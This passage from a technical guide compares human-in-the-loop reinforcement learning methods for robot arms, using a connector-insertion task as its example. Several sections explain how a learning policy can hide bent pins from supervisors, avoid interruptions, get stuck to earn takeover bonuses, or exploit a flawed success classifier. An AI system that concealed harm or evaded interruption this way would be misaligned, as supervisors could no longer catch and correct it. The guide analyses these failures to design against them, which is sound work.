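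SiLRI assumes that consistent behaviour is good behaviour. But people can be consistently inefficient, like the operators in Stranghöner and colleagues' study who aligned one axis at a time. A more serious problem arises when people take over for safety. Someone who sees a hand near the socket will pull the robot's arm back every time, and SiLRI will treat that consistency as a strong reason to retreat.

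Mo and colleagues tested something close to this on the sandbag task. SiLRI succeeded in 66% of attempts when corrections moved the robot towards the desired path, and in 30% when all corrections moved it away from unsafe regions.

Their own method, OHP-RL, fell less, from 68% to 52%. For each takeover, it stores both the person's action $a_p$ and the policy's rejected action $a_w$, then adds this term to the policy's loss:

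$$g(s)\,\big(\lVert\tilde a-a_p\rVert-\lVert\tilde a-a_w\rVert\big)$$

where $\tilde a$ is what the policy would do now. The term pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate $g(s)$, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger where the critic still rates the person's action above the policy's. A correction can therefore discourage a dangerous push even if the retreat that followed did nothing for the task. But 52% is still a large drop, and the comparison covers one task.

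### What a penalty for takeovers teaches

Giving takeovers a positive or negative reward changes which behaviour earns the most, and that behaviour may not be the one the engineer wants.

RLIF's reward never rises above zero, so an arm that hovers above the board until the time runs out earns as much as one that inserts the plug, unless the supervisor also takes over when nothing is happening. A penalty can also teach the arm to fail where people are unlikely to notice. Suppose the arm sometimes bends pins by pushing too hard. The supervisor takes over in 80% of these cases when the arm pushes from the left, but in only 10% when it pushes from the right, where the gripper blocks the view. The expected penalty is 0.8 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so an algorithm that raises the reward will favour pushing from the right, even without any intention to deceive. The takeover rate then falls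 while the damage continues.

EIL has the same weakness because it treats any push that nobody notices as good enough. The remedy is to measure harm with sensors, keep it as a separate cost, and inspect some of the attempts where nobody took over.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, examined a more general problem. A robot may learn to avoid interruptions, or to seek them, even if nobody rewards or penalises them, because an interruption changes how much task reward the robot goes on to earn. Whether this happens depends on how the learner estimates the value of the next state. Two standard algorithms use these targets:

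$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}})$$

Suppose the arm reaches a point from which it could finish in 10 steps, but the worker almost always takes over there to let a delivery pass, after which the attempt needs 60 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, Sarsa assigns that point a value close to 0.55 because it uses the worker's action and what followed. Q-learning assigns it 0.90, the value of the best action the arm could have taken. If a detour around the delivery route leaves 30 steps and is worth 0.74, only Sarsa learns to take it.

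Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is unaffected in this sense if interruptions leave it enough opportunity to explore. They also proved that a small change to Sarsa gives it the same property. The proof applies to problems with a finite number of states, not to neural networks with camera images. HIL-SERL's critic has a similar structure, because its target uses the current policy's next action rather than the person's.

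If the program records a takeover as the end of an attempt with no reward, the interruption becomes part of the task, and any learning algorithm will train the robot to avoid it. An algorithm that ignores interruptions, however, loses the information about why they happened. For example, if the worker always stops the arm before it reaches a hand, the log contains no collisions, and the critic has to estimate what would have happened without data. The cost function and the safety filter have to supply that information.

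### What a bonus for takeovers teaches

Q-OIL, the algorithm of Teegavarapu and colleagues, instead adds a bonus to the reward for steps where a human has taken over. The bonus draws the policy towards the human's corrections, which are often inefficient but usually explore more useful places than random movements do.

A simple bonus would backfire. Suppose the arm can insert the plug in 10 steps, which is worth $0.99^{10}=0.904$. It could also get stuck, wait for help on steps 8 to 12 and finish on step 20. With a bonus of 0.1 for each takeover step, that route is worth

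$$0.99^{20}+0.1\,(0.99^{8}+0.99^{9}+0.99^{10}+0.99^{11}+0.99^{12})=0.818+0.452=1.27$$

The arm would get more reward by getting stuck, because the bonus increases the value of the takeover states and the critic passes this value back to the earlier actions that made the takeover necessary.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic $Q_{\text{task}}$ never sees the bonus. The optimistic critic $Q_{\text{opt}}$, which the policy follows, includes the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

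$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)&\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\\
Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)&\leftarrow r+b\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{takeover}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')
\end{aligned}
$$

At the first decision, the slow route now has a value of 0.818 and the quick one 0.904, so getting stuck no longer increases the return. If the arm does get stuck, the worker's first corrective action has a value of $0.1+0.99^{12}=0.986$, which strongly favors trying it. The policy's loss also includes a small imitation term for corrections.

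The bonus can still distort choices during a correction. With the bonus, the worker's 12-step solution is worth 0.986, more than the 0.980 for an action that would finish in two steps. This distortion shrinks as the robot gathers its own data. If only 20 of 100 stored examples of an action come from takeovers, its average bonus is 0.02.

Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus inflated the values of all the squares the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck, whereas it reached the goal with two critics. In simulated manipulation, success stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, but a version with one critic did worse as the bonus increased.

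On a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of other methods on three tasks, with almost 30% less human effort. In the clearest test, a robot used two arms to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. After training with Q-OIL, it succeeded in half of 30 attempts, compared with none for the same method without the bonus. Training took 17 takeovers with the bonus and 36 without it. In a second task, pouring coffee beans, the success rates were 70% and 30%, but with only 10 attempts each, chance could explain the difference.

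### RECAP: labelling better and worse actions

The methods so far mostly train small networks while the robot works. RECAP, which Amin and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, retrains a large pretrained robot model in rounds. It first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of the task. Each round then has four stages:

1. The robots collect attempts with the current policy, and people give success labels. Sometimes people also make corrections.
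2. A critic learns from all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The critic's estimates determine a label for each action, positive or negative.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input.

To predict the steps remaining, the critic divides the range of possible returns into 201 bins and learns the probability of each from the actual outcomes of attempts, whereas HIL-SERL's critic builds one estimate on another. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be less accurate in principle, but found it simple and reliable.

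To label an action, the program compares the critic's estimates before and after a short stretch of movement:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

The paper uses $N=50$ steps, which is one second on its robots. For the connector arm, one second is 10 steps. If the predicted number of steps remaining falls from 80 to 65 over that second, the advantage is $-10-65+80=5$, so the arm gained five steps more than expected. If it falls only to 75, the advantage is $-5$.

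The team labeled an action positive if its advantage exceeded a threshold, usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data qualified, and negative otherwise. The model receives the label as a short piece of text. While the robot is working, the label is always positive. During training, the team left out the label 30% of the time so that the model also learned how the robot acts on average.

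Bayes' rule explains why asking for positive actions improves the policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{positive})=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{positive}\mid s)}$$

Suppose the arm wiggles the plug in 20% of insertions and pushes it straight in the other 80%. If 80% of the wiggling insertions and 30% of the pushing insertions are positive, then 40% of all insertions are positive. Wiggling accounts for $0.2\times0.8/0.4=40\%$ of those positive insertions, so the new policy wiggles twice as often as the old one. Another round can raise the share again.

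The policy also learns from bad actions, because they are examples of what to associate with the negative label. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions little weight, and with a version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On the same laundry data, advantage-weighted regression produced reasonable success rates but slower robots, and PPO did not perform well. Improving on the starting policy was hard with either method. RECAP did worse on this task when the team trained it only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts.

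### RECAP's results and its treatment of corrections

For box assembly, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 that a person supervised and could correct. Boxes completed per hour dropped after the first round and doubled in the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes with about 90% success within the ten-minute limit. On a simpler shirt-folding task, two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts, with no corrections, raised hourly output by 50%.

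Another experiment targeted a single fault. The team laid a shirt on the table in a position from which the original policy often folded it incorrectly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The connector arm would need 10 continuous hours to make that many attempts. The result shows that RECAP can repair a known fault without human corrections, but every attempt began from the same kind of position, so the experiment did not test whether the repair harmed other behaviour.

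RECAP labels every correction as positive, regardless of the critic's estimate. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. Some corrections leave the robot further from success, and RECAP would teach the policy to imitate those too.

The critic could also overestimate the value of getting stuck, because it learns from what happened after people helped. Suppose a jam is worth −300 if nobody helps and −70 if someone does. If people help in 60% of jams, the average is −162. A careful approach that never jams but takes 200 steps is worth −200, so the critic assigns the jam a higher value. More attempts without help reduce this error. The engineer could instead count every attempt with a takeover as a failure, but that penalizes takeovers and creates the incentive to avoid them.

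Amin and colleagues describe their approach to exploration as relatively naive. New solutions come only from the policy's randomness and from people. In the connector example, if the arm never wiggles the plug, there is no wiggling to label as positive, so further rounds will not discover it. RECAP also has no separate penalty for harm. Its large penalty for failure discourages breaking a board only if the person labeling success notices the damage.

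### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

Training a robot on its recent failures can make it worse at tasks it had already learned. For example, if a new batch of connectors arrives and the program trains only on that batch, the loss doesn't measure how well the arm still handles the old ones.

Mixing the data puts that measurement back. With half of each batch from the old store and half from the new, the training program minimises

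$$L=\tfrac12 L_{\text{old}}+\tfrac12 L_{\text{new}}$$

A change that lowers the error on new connectors by 0.8 but raises it by 1.0 on old ones increases $L$ by 0.1, so training will tend not to make it. HIL-SERL's equal sampling also discourages such changes, although its main purpose is to supply successful examples. It does so indirectly, because the old data keep the critic accurate and the policy has to follow the critic.

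Mixing old data into each batch protects a behaviour only in proportion to how often it appears in the old store. If recoveries from a tilted plug make up 5% of that store, and half of each batch comes from it, they make up only 2.5% of the batch. A rare but important behaviour, such as waiting for a hand to move away, may hardly appear at all. The engineer can store such cases separately and sample from them at a fixed rate. Old data can also become wrong, for example when new gripper pads change how the plug slips.

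As a second safeguard, RECAP restarts both the critic and the policy from their original pretrained checkpoints in each round and trains them on all the data for the task. If each round continued from the last, small unwanted changes could accumulate. Amin and colleagues found that restarting helped avoid this drift, but they report this from practical experience, not from a controlled comparison, and think that continuing from the latest version might also work. Restarting takes a lot of computation, since a round took between 20 and 520 hours of computing on a high-end data-centre processor, depending on the task and the amount of data.

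Even when most of the model is frozen, as in RL Token, the small network that still learns can forget.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Good fit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Skilled operators, no reliable success label | Copies poor corrections and rarely surpasses the operator |
| EIL and RLIF | People spot mistakes better than they fix them | Unnoticed harm counts as acceptable |
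| HIL-SERL | A short task, a reliable success label and hours of robot time | Needs many takeovers early on |
| SiLRI | Corrections that advance the task and agree with one another | Learns to retreat if people mostly take over for safety |
| Q-OIL | Few, uneven corrections and little robot time | Little evidence outside its own study |
| RECAP | A large model, several robots and retraining between shifts | Expensive rounds, and no way to discover movements that nobody tries |

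The published rankings depend heavily on who ran the comparison and how long training lasted. HIL-SERL came close to perfect success in its own study but learned too slowly in four-participant tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Those tests allowed at most 12,000 steps, which would take 20 minutes on the connector arm, while HIL-SERL needed 1 to 2.5 hours to reach the results in its own study. HIL-SERL is therefore a stronger option for an engineer with a whole shift available than that comparison suggests.

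HIL-SERL is a sensible first choice for the connector arm because the task is short, an electrical test can supply the success label, and the method suits a small insertion network. If learning stalls because corrections are too rare, the engineer can add Q-OIL's bonus, but only together with the second critic. RECAP makes more sense if most failures begin before the insertion.

Whichever method the engineer chooses, people should record why they took over, for instance with one button for "stuck" and another for "dangerous". Corrections marked "stuck" can serve as examples. Those marked "dangerous" should count towards the cost, and the program should not copy the retreat as a way to insert a plug. If the log also contains the policy's rejected action at each takeover, the engineer can train policies with several of these methods on the same shift's data and compare them before choosing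 one.

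## Running the learning loop on real robots

A learning algorithm needs a steady supply of correctly labeled attempts. Each cycle has five steps, and a fault at any of them can stop the learning or teach the arm the wrong thing.

| Step | What happens with the connector arm | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The policy makes up to 300 decisions | Actions arrive late, or the hardware fails |
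| Verdict | A person or a program gives a success label | A half-seated plug counts as a success |
| Reset | The plug and the arm return to a starting position | The plug falls, or every attempt starts from the same pose |
| Update | The training program learns from the new data | Training falls behind the robot |
| New checkpoint | The arm loads the new version | The policy changes partway through an insertion |

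### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

A person can usually tell whether a plug is seated by looking at it or tugging it, but has to check after every attempt. A trained classifier, such as the one in HIL-SERL, learns from labelled images and can then detect success without a person. It needs new examples for each task, and a change of camera position can make it unreliable. A vision-language model needs only images and a written description of success, so an engineer can use the same model for many tasks.

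These general-purpose models still make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested them on 2,197 real attempts from 14 sources and found a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors fine-tuned for the job did worse. This is a reason to distrust a classifier trained elsewhere, though one trained on the engineer's own task could still work.

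Suppose the model correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. In 100 attempts by the connector arm, it accepts 46 of the 60 successes and 9 of the 40 failures, so about one accepted attempt in six is a failure. Success labels are less reliable when the policy is weaker. If the policy succeeded only 20% of the time, more than half of the accepted attempts would be failures.

A classifier's errors also tend to repeat, which is how a robot learns movements that are wrongly scored as successes. Suppose the classifier accepts a plug resting on the left rim of the socket 90% of the time, because it looks seated to the camera, while attempts to seat the plug properly succeed 60% of the time. Resting the plug on the rim then earns an average reward of 0.9 instead of 0.6, so the policy shifts towards doing that. The recorded success rate rises to 90% while the true rate falls to zero.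 A person's random mistakes would slow learning, but they wouldn't consistently reward one wrong movement.

Failures that look like successes are common in precise work. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes partly trained policies whose failures on a real robot were often almost indistinguishable from successes, for example because the gripper opened slightly too early. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically labeled attempts at plugging in a cable and sorting bricks as successes or failures. For earbuds, a person had to check the labels because the vision-language model could not distinguish an earbud resting on its case from one seated in its slot.

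Other sensors can help separate these cases. In the computer-assembly data from *Facet-0* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the force when a part seats is roughly ten times the force during alignment. A plug left on the rim would not produce that peak, but a jammed plug might. For the connector arm, an electrical test of the finished connection is a better check than force or images.

### Putting the parts back

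Resets can take more of a person's time than corrections. Suppose someone spends 2 seconds labelling each connector attempt and 15 seconds putting the parts back. At the rate of help assumed earlier, corrections take 2 seconds per attempt on average. Resets also bring the person's hands within the arm's reach, so the arm must stay still until they are clear.

An early way to automate this work was to have the robot learn the reset as well as the task. Leave No Trace (2018) trained a policy for each, according to *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). For the connector arm, the reset policy would learn to pull the plug out. Later researchers chose tasks so that the end of one could be the start of another.

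Fang and colleagues object that a robot that can restore any scene may already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn. For example, a plug that has rolled under the board can be harder to retrieve than to insert. Their system, FIND, leaves the scene as it is and chooses a task that is possible from that state. In one six-hour run, it made 456 attempts, and people had to recover the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes.

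Other recent systems automate only the easy resets. Su and colleagues' PARTS system can lower a brick to the table and release it, but a person has to remove a seated earbud or pick one up from the floor. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) automates how a robot improves from its failures, but people still reset the scene between attempts.

A programmed reset works well for the connector arm, which can pull the plug straight out and return to the start, but the program should vary the starting position. Su and colleagues found that quick resets made consecutive attempts begin from nearly the same scene. The policy could then learn corrections that worked only for that scene, and fail when earlier parts of the task left the objects in a slightly different position.

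### Delay, wear and changing conditions

The arm keeps moving while the policy processes a camera image. Deng and colleagues report a command delay of 50 milliseconds for tasks such as fitting processors and memory modules. In the 96-robot study, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy ran on remote servers, and 83% of the operations that returned actions to the robots took 200 to 250 milliseconds. That time may include waiting for the computation as well as the network.

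If the connector arm moves sideways at 5 mm per second to find the socket, it travels 0.25 mm during a 50-millisecond delay and 1.25 mm during a 250-millisecond delay. The longer delay is enough to make the arm miss a socket with a clearance of a few tenths of a millimetre. For safety, the backup policy has to run on the arm's own controller, because the connection to a remote computer could drop while the arm is pressing on the board.

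Wear can distort the results as well as damage the equipment. A connector that lasts 500 insertions, for example, would wear out in just over four hours at 30 seconds per attempt. If the socket loosens as it wears, the success rate may rise even though the policy has not improved. The engineer can check for this by fitting a new connector and repeating the test.

A change in lighting can affect the success classifier as well as the policy. If the classifier starts to reject good insertions, training will discourage the policy from making them. One precaution is to keep a properly seated plug and a half-seated one beside the board and run the classifier on both at the start of each shift.

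Robots usually need new data to handle new parts. Deng and colleagues' model averaged 82% success on five computer-assembly tasks after they adapted it to each one. On a module it had not seen before, the model reached 45% success after ten demonstrations and three hours of training, compared with 5% for the strongest alternative.

Such problems are easier to diagnose when several arms do the same job. A drop in success on one arm suggests wear or poor calibration, while a drop on all of them suggests a new batch of parts or a bad checkpoint.

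### TIDE: updating the policy during a session

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, describe TIDE, an online learning system for a robot with two arms. It updates a pretrained policy of three billion parameters without a critic or a reward model. The policy first learns from demonstrations of the task. A person then watches it work and takes over when necessary, while the system repeats these steps:

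1. It records each action and whether it came from the person or the policy.
2. At the end of the attempt, the person confirms whether the task is complete. The system keeps successful attempts, including those rescued by a takeover, and discards the others.
3. The training program learns from the kept attempts and the original demonstrations.
4. After every five kept attempts, it produces a new checkpoint.
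5. The robot loads the checkpoint between attempts, so the policy never changes during one.

The policy takes a label for the source of each action as an extra input, much like RECAP's positive and negative labels. It learns to act as people did when the label is "human" and as its earlier versions did when the label is "policy". When the robot is working, the label is always set to "human". Training can therefore use the robot's own actions without teaching it to repeat the mistakes that led to a takeover. But the label doesn't record how well the person acted, so the policy can still copy a clumsy correction.

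TIDE's policy plans 50 actions at a time, and it trains only on sequences of 50 that come entirely from one source. The connector arm's 50-decision correction at the rim of the socket would provide one such sequence, compared with 41 if sequences were ten actions long.

Whenever control passes between the person and the policy, the robot deletes any actions left in its queue. Otherwise, after a person pulled the arm back from the socket and returned control, the arm could carry out a push queued before the takeover.

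One task was to insert a screwdriver bit into a holder. The session produced 41 successful attempts and 21.6 minutes of recorded movement, of which the person controlled about 48 seconds. At the rates Gu and colleagues give, training took about 52 minutes on eight high-end data-centre processors. Because training ran alongside the attempts and resets, the whole session took less than an hour, as did the sessions for the other tasks.

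The other tasks were folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. After training, each policy made 20 attempts per task without help. TIDE got further through all four tasks than both the starting policy and a policy trained on a matching amount of extra demonstrations.

Gu and colleagues also tested a simpler schedule. They kept the policy fixed while collecting data with takeovers for the same length of time, then did the same amount of training. Both methods completed the same number of bit insertions. TIDE had one more success on each towel task and two more on the chain task. Four extra successes in 80 attempts could easily be chance, and the researchers call the two methods comparable.

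Immediate updates therefore didn't clearly produce a better final policy. They let the robot use improved versions during the session instead of waiting for a separate round of training, about an hour in these experiments. The takeover rate fell during the bit-insertion session, so the person may have had less to do, although the researchers note that the updates may not have caused the decline. For an arm beside a person, testing a checkpoint before use is usually worth the extra hour. Immediate updates would be more valuable if a new batch of connectors made the current policy useless in the middle of a shift.

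The source labels seem to matter more than the timing. On bit insertion, TIDE completed 80% of the task's stages on average, compared with 65% without the labels and 67.5% when its new data included only human actions. These figures come from one task, and Gu and colleagues did not repeat the training sessions to measure how much the results vary.

Keeping only successes can also bias the data. If the connector arm always fails with one type of socket, that type disappears from the new training data. The engineer should store the failures separately, since they also show how the arm causes harm.

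### Collective Experience Learning: using failures to choose what to practise

Collective Experience Learning (CEL), the approach in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, also copies only successful actions. But it uses failures to decide which successes deserve the most practice, as follows:

1. After a failed attempt, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end. It leaves out the final third of a second, when the task may already have gone wrong.
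2. It describes each moment by features of the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for stretches that look similar and happen in the same order, even if they took up to twice as long.
4. It selects the ten closest matches, adds a second before and after each, and makes the policy more likely to train on them.

If one connector arm jams at the rim, for example, the policy gets more practice on another arm's successful approach to the same rim. The program does this by updating a weight $w$ for each short sequence of successful actions:

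$$w\leftarrow 0.88\,w+o$$

where $o$ is the share of the sequence that lies inside a selected stretch. New sequences start at 0.5. After one failure, a sequence entirely inside a selected stretch has a weight of 1.44 and one outside has 0.44, so the program samples the first more than three times as often. Repeated failures of the same kind raise the weight further, while the factor of 0.88 gradually reduces the influence of old failures.

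This method raised phone-packaging success from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. A second task, phone charging, is closer to the connector arm's job because the robot has to push a plug into a power strip. Success on that task rose from 60% to 97.5% with 16 robots.

The choice of which successes to copy made a large difference. With 16 robots, phone packaging reached 86.7% when failures guided the selection but only 64.2% when the program sampled all successes equally. The starting policy reached 79.2%, so a robot can get worse by copying its own successes indiscriminately.

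Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots also produced far more data than 16. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more attempts. With only eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started at packaging phones and assembling a stool.

The study also varied how often the robots received a new policy. They succeeded in 86.7% of test attempts with updates every 500 training steps, 80% with updates every 1,500 and 75% with updates every 100. The researchers suggest that when updates are very frequent, the robots collect too little experience with each version of the policy. With 120 attempts per setting, the difference between 500 and 1,500 could be chance, but the results don't support updating as often as possible.

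False successes could be especially harmful to this method. A half-seated plug that someone has labelled a success looks very much like a failed insertion, so the search would tend to select it for extra practice.

### Keeping 96 robots running

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts. A fault interrupted one or more robots every 22 minutes on average. Of the 30 incidents, 19 began with computing or network problems and nine with hardware problems, including joints, batteries and sensors. Half of the hardware faults ended within about eight minutes, but one lasted 72 minutes. The run took place on a single day, which is too short to show gradual wear.

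The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults because each fault stopped only the robots it affected. A robot stores its current attempt locally and sends it for training once a person has labelled it. If its control program crashes, the system discards the unfinished attempt and restarts the program while the other robots continue. The restarted program rejects any action meant for the crashed one, because that action was based on an earlier observation and the scene may have changed. Without this check, the robot could make a dangerous movement, and the training data could pair an action with the wrong observation.

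The researchers used the day's records to estimate how many attempts the robots would have completed under two other designs. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, the robots would have completed 86% as many attempts as they did. If each update had waited for one attempt from every robot, they would have completed only 33% as many, mainly because attempts and pauses varied so much in length.

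Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were carrying out the task at any moment, so almost a third were idle. Faults explain little of this idle time, and resets paused the robots far more often than faults did.

### Practising where the policy is weak

Even a robot that never stops can waste most of its time practising what it already does well. Suppose the connector arm succeeds at 98% of approaches, 95% of grasps and 64% of insertions, which gives an overall success rate of about 60%. Perfecting the approach would raise this to only 61%, while improving insertion to 90% would raise it to 84%.

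PARTS, the system from Su and colleagues, therefore practises only the weak subtasks. A person picks them and specifies where each one starts, what counts as success and which movements may change. AI coding agents then write programs that start each practice attempt, judge it and reset the scene where possible. The original policy stays frozen, and a small residual policy makes limited corrections during these subtasks.

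The weak subtask may come before the one that visibly fails. For example, a robot may pick up an earbud but hold it at an angle that makes insertion difficult. PARTS counts a preparatory step as successful only if it leaves the objects ready for the next step. For the connector arm, a grasp that leaves the plug badly tilted should count as a failure even if the plug doesn't fall.

After 29 minutes of practice, success at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95%. After 17 minutes, the share of toy bricks that a robot sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. Success with the earbuds quadrupled. Su and colleagues also report that complete-task success on their two-armed robot rose from 32% to 61%, but these figures seem to average the share of bricks sorted with the earbud success rate. If so, earbud success rose from 10% to 40%. Each test had only 20 attempts.

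PARTS outperformed three other methods given the same amount of robot time. The comparison did not count the work of specifying the subtasks, and none of the methods received the human corrections that some of them normally use. The result is good evidence that concentrating practice helps when robot time is scarce, but not that it reduces total human effort.

FIND chooses between whole tasks. It tracks the success rate $\hat p_i$ over the last 20 attempts at each task and gives the task the weight

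$$w_i=\max(\epsilon,\ 1-\hat p_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small minimum that keeps every task in occasional use. If three tasks are possible in the current scene and their success rates are 90%, 50% and 20%, FIND chooses them 7%, 36% and 57% of the time. Across eight tasks, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people.

The formula favours tasks that the robot fails, whether or not it can learn them. A task that is impossible with the current gripper would get the highest weight. Fang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the starting policy already has some ability at every task. FIND also relies on a vision-language model that compares images from before and after each attempt. If the model regularly mistakes failures at one task for successes, the robot will practise that task too little.

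The same idea applies to starting positions. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a policy that was nearly perfect from most positions, but a small region accounted for almost all its failures. The method returns to positions where the policy has failed and samples new ones to find unknown weaknesses. An operator places the objects. Because a correction shows only how to recover from a mistake, the method sometimes also requests a demonstration of what the robot should have done in the first place.

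### The work left to people

| System | Before the robot practised | While it practised |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Gave demonstrations | Watched, took over and confirmed each success |
| CEL | Gave demonstrations and corrections | Labelled attempts, reset the scenes and monitored safety |
| PARTS | Gave demonstrations and specified the weak subtasks | Checked earbud labels, did the difficult resets and chose checkpoints |
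| FIND | Gave demonstrations and defined the possible tasks | Recovered the scene when the robot could not continue |

All four systems still needed people nearby. CEL changed its operators' work more than it reduced it. They no longer had to steer the robots through difficult movements, but in one day they labeled almost 10,000 attempts and reset the scenes. More people can label and reset than can steer, so a large fleet is easier to staff, but the number of labels still grows with the number of attempts.

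The connector arm can automate more of this work than a robot that packs phones. With the electrical test and the programmed reset, a person has to step in only when the arm drops the plug. If that happens in one attempt out of 20 and takes 15 seconds to fix, the person spends an average of 0.75 seconds per attempt, compared with 17 seconds when labeling and resetting every attempt by hand.

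## Testing an updated policy and deciding whether to release it

Suppose overnight training produces a new checkpoint for the connector arm. With it, the arm may insert more plugs than before, but it may also pass closer to the worker's hand on the way to the socket. Someone has to test the new checkpoint and decide whether the results justify replacing the old one.

### Why each checkpoint needs its own evidence

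Training changes weights that affect the arm's behaviour in every state, so a clean safety record applies only to the version that produced it. Suppose the old version made 30,000 attempts without harm, and the update makes the arm push sideways whenever a loose cable lies across the board. The old record contains no information about that push. If loose cables appear in one attempt in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that none will appear in a 100-attempt test of the new version.

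Some evidence from testing the old policy still applies to the new one. If the engineer has verified that the safety filter blocks every fast command near a hand, whatever the policy proposes, that result holds for the new policy. A record of the old policy and the filter working together is weaker evidence, because the new policy may take the arm into states where nobody has tested the filter. If training changed only a small insertion network, the engineer can reuse tests of the approach motion, which that network doesn't control.

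Online learning leaves little time to test each new version of a policy. Gu and colleagues' TIDE, which trains while the robot works, produced a new checkpoint after every five successful attempts. They ran their 20 test attempts per task after training, so the results don't measure how well the versions used during training performed.

### How much a clean test record proves

If a checkpoint succeeds in all $n$ test attempts, the lower confidence bound is the success rate $p$ at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

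$$p^n=0.05,\qquad p=0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n=20$, this gives 0.86, so 20 successes in 20 trials support only the claim that the success rate is at least about 86%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

The calculation for harm is similar. If $n$ independent attempts cause no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm $q$ satisfies

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996.

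| Claim at 95% confidence | Harm-free attempts needed | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in fewer than 1 attempt in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours |

One harmful attempt raises the last requirement to about 47,000 attempts, or 395 hours. Ten arms could share the work, but only if they all ran the same version of the policy.

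These bounds hold only if the test attempts resemble the arm's real work. If the worker reaches across the arm in 2% of attempts, 30,000 attempts include 600 reaches. If none of those reaches causes harm, they support a risk below about 1 in 200 when a hand is in the way, compared with 1 in 10,000 across all attempts. The engineer can get better evidence in less time by staging reaches with a dummy hand. In 25 hours, 3,000 staged reaches without harm would support a risk below 1 in 1,000.

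The number of robots matters too. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 98.3% success rate at phone packaging corresponds to 118 successes in 120 trials, which supports a claim of about 94.8% success. But the trials used only two robots. If both performed acceptably, the same formula would support only a claim that at least 22% of all robots would do so, because $0.05^{1/2}=0.22$. Supporting a claim of 95% would take 59 robots, all performing acceptably.

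Choosing the best of several checkpoints also inflates its score. If ten versions all succeed 80% of the time and each makes 20 attempts, there is a 51% chance that at least one succeeds 19 or 20 times. The engineer should therefore test the chosen version again on new attempts. Showing that one version is better than another takes even more testing. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, with a one-sided 5% test, requires about 280 attempts per version.

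### Why a falling takeover rate can mislead

If takeovers become rarer, the policy may need less help, or the supervisor may be missing more problems. Ignoring unnecessary takeovers,

$$P(\text{takeover})=P(\text{trouble})\times P(\text{supervisor responds}\mid\text{trouble})$$

Suppose the connector arm gets into trouble in 20% of attempts during its first week, and the supervisor responds to 90% of those cases, taking over in 18% of attempts. By the fourth week, the log shows takeovers in only 9% of attempts, which could have happened in two ways. The policy may have improved, so that trouble now occurs in only 10% of attempts and the supervisor still responds to 90% of cases. Or trouble may be just as common as before, but a supervisor who is tired or trusts the arm too much now responds to only 45% of cases.

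The takeover rate, which counts control steps, is even harder to interpret. If the supervisor learns to free a jammed plug in 25 steps instead of 50, the rate halves without any change in the policy. An easier batch of connectors would also lower it. Gu and colleagues use the rate only to compare the burden of supervision within a task, and state that it does not measure how well the robot works alone.

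An engineer can separate these explanations by staging harmless faults. If the supervisor responds to 18 of 40 staged faults, or about 45%, then takeovers in 9% of attempts suggest trouble in about 20%. A second person can also review a random sample of recordings in which nobody took over. Both checks are worth doing during normal work, but a release decision should rest on trials in which nobody helps the robot. A person can still press the emergency stop, and the engineer then counts the trial as a failure and records the reason.

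### A release procedure

No single test covers ordinary performance, rare harm and changes after release, so the engineer needs several steps, each of which can miss some problems.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set of old and new cases | Lost skills and the return of known faults | Situations that nobody included |
| Trials without takeover | Dependence on human help | Harm too rare to appear in the trials |
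| Robots kept out of training | Behaviour that suits only the training robots | Differences between workplaces |
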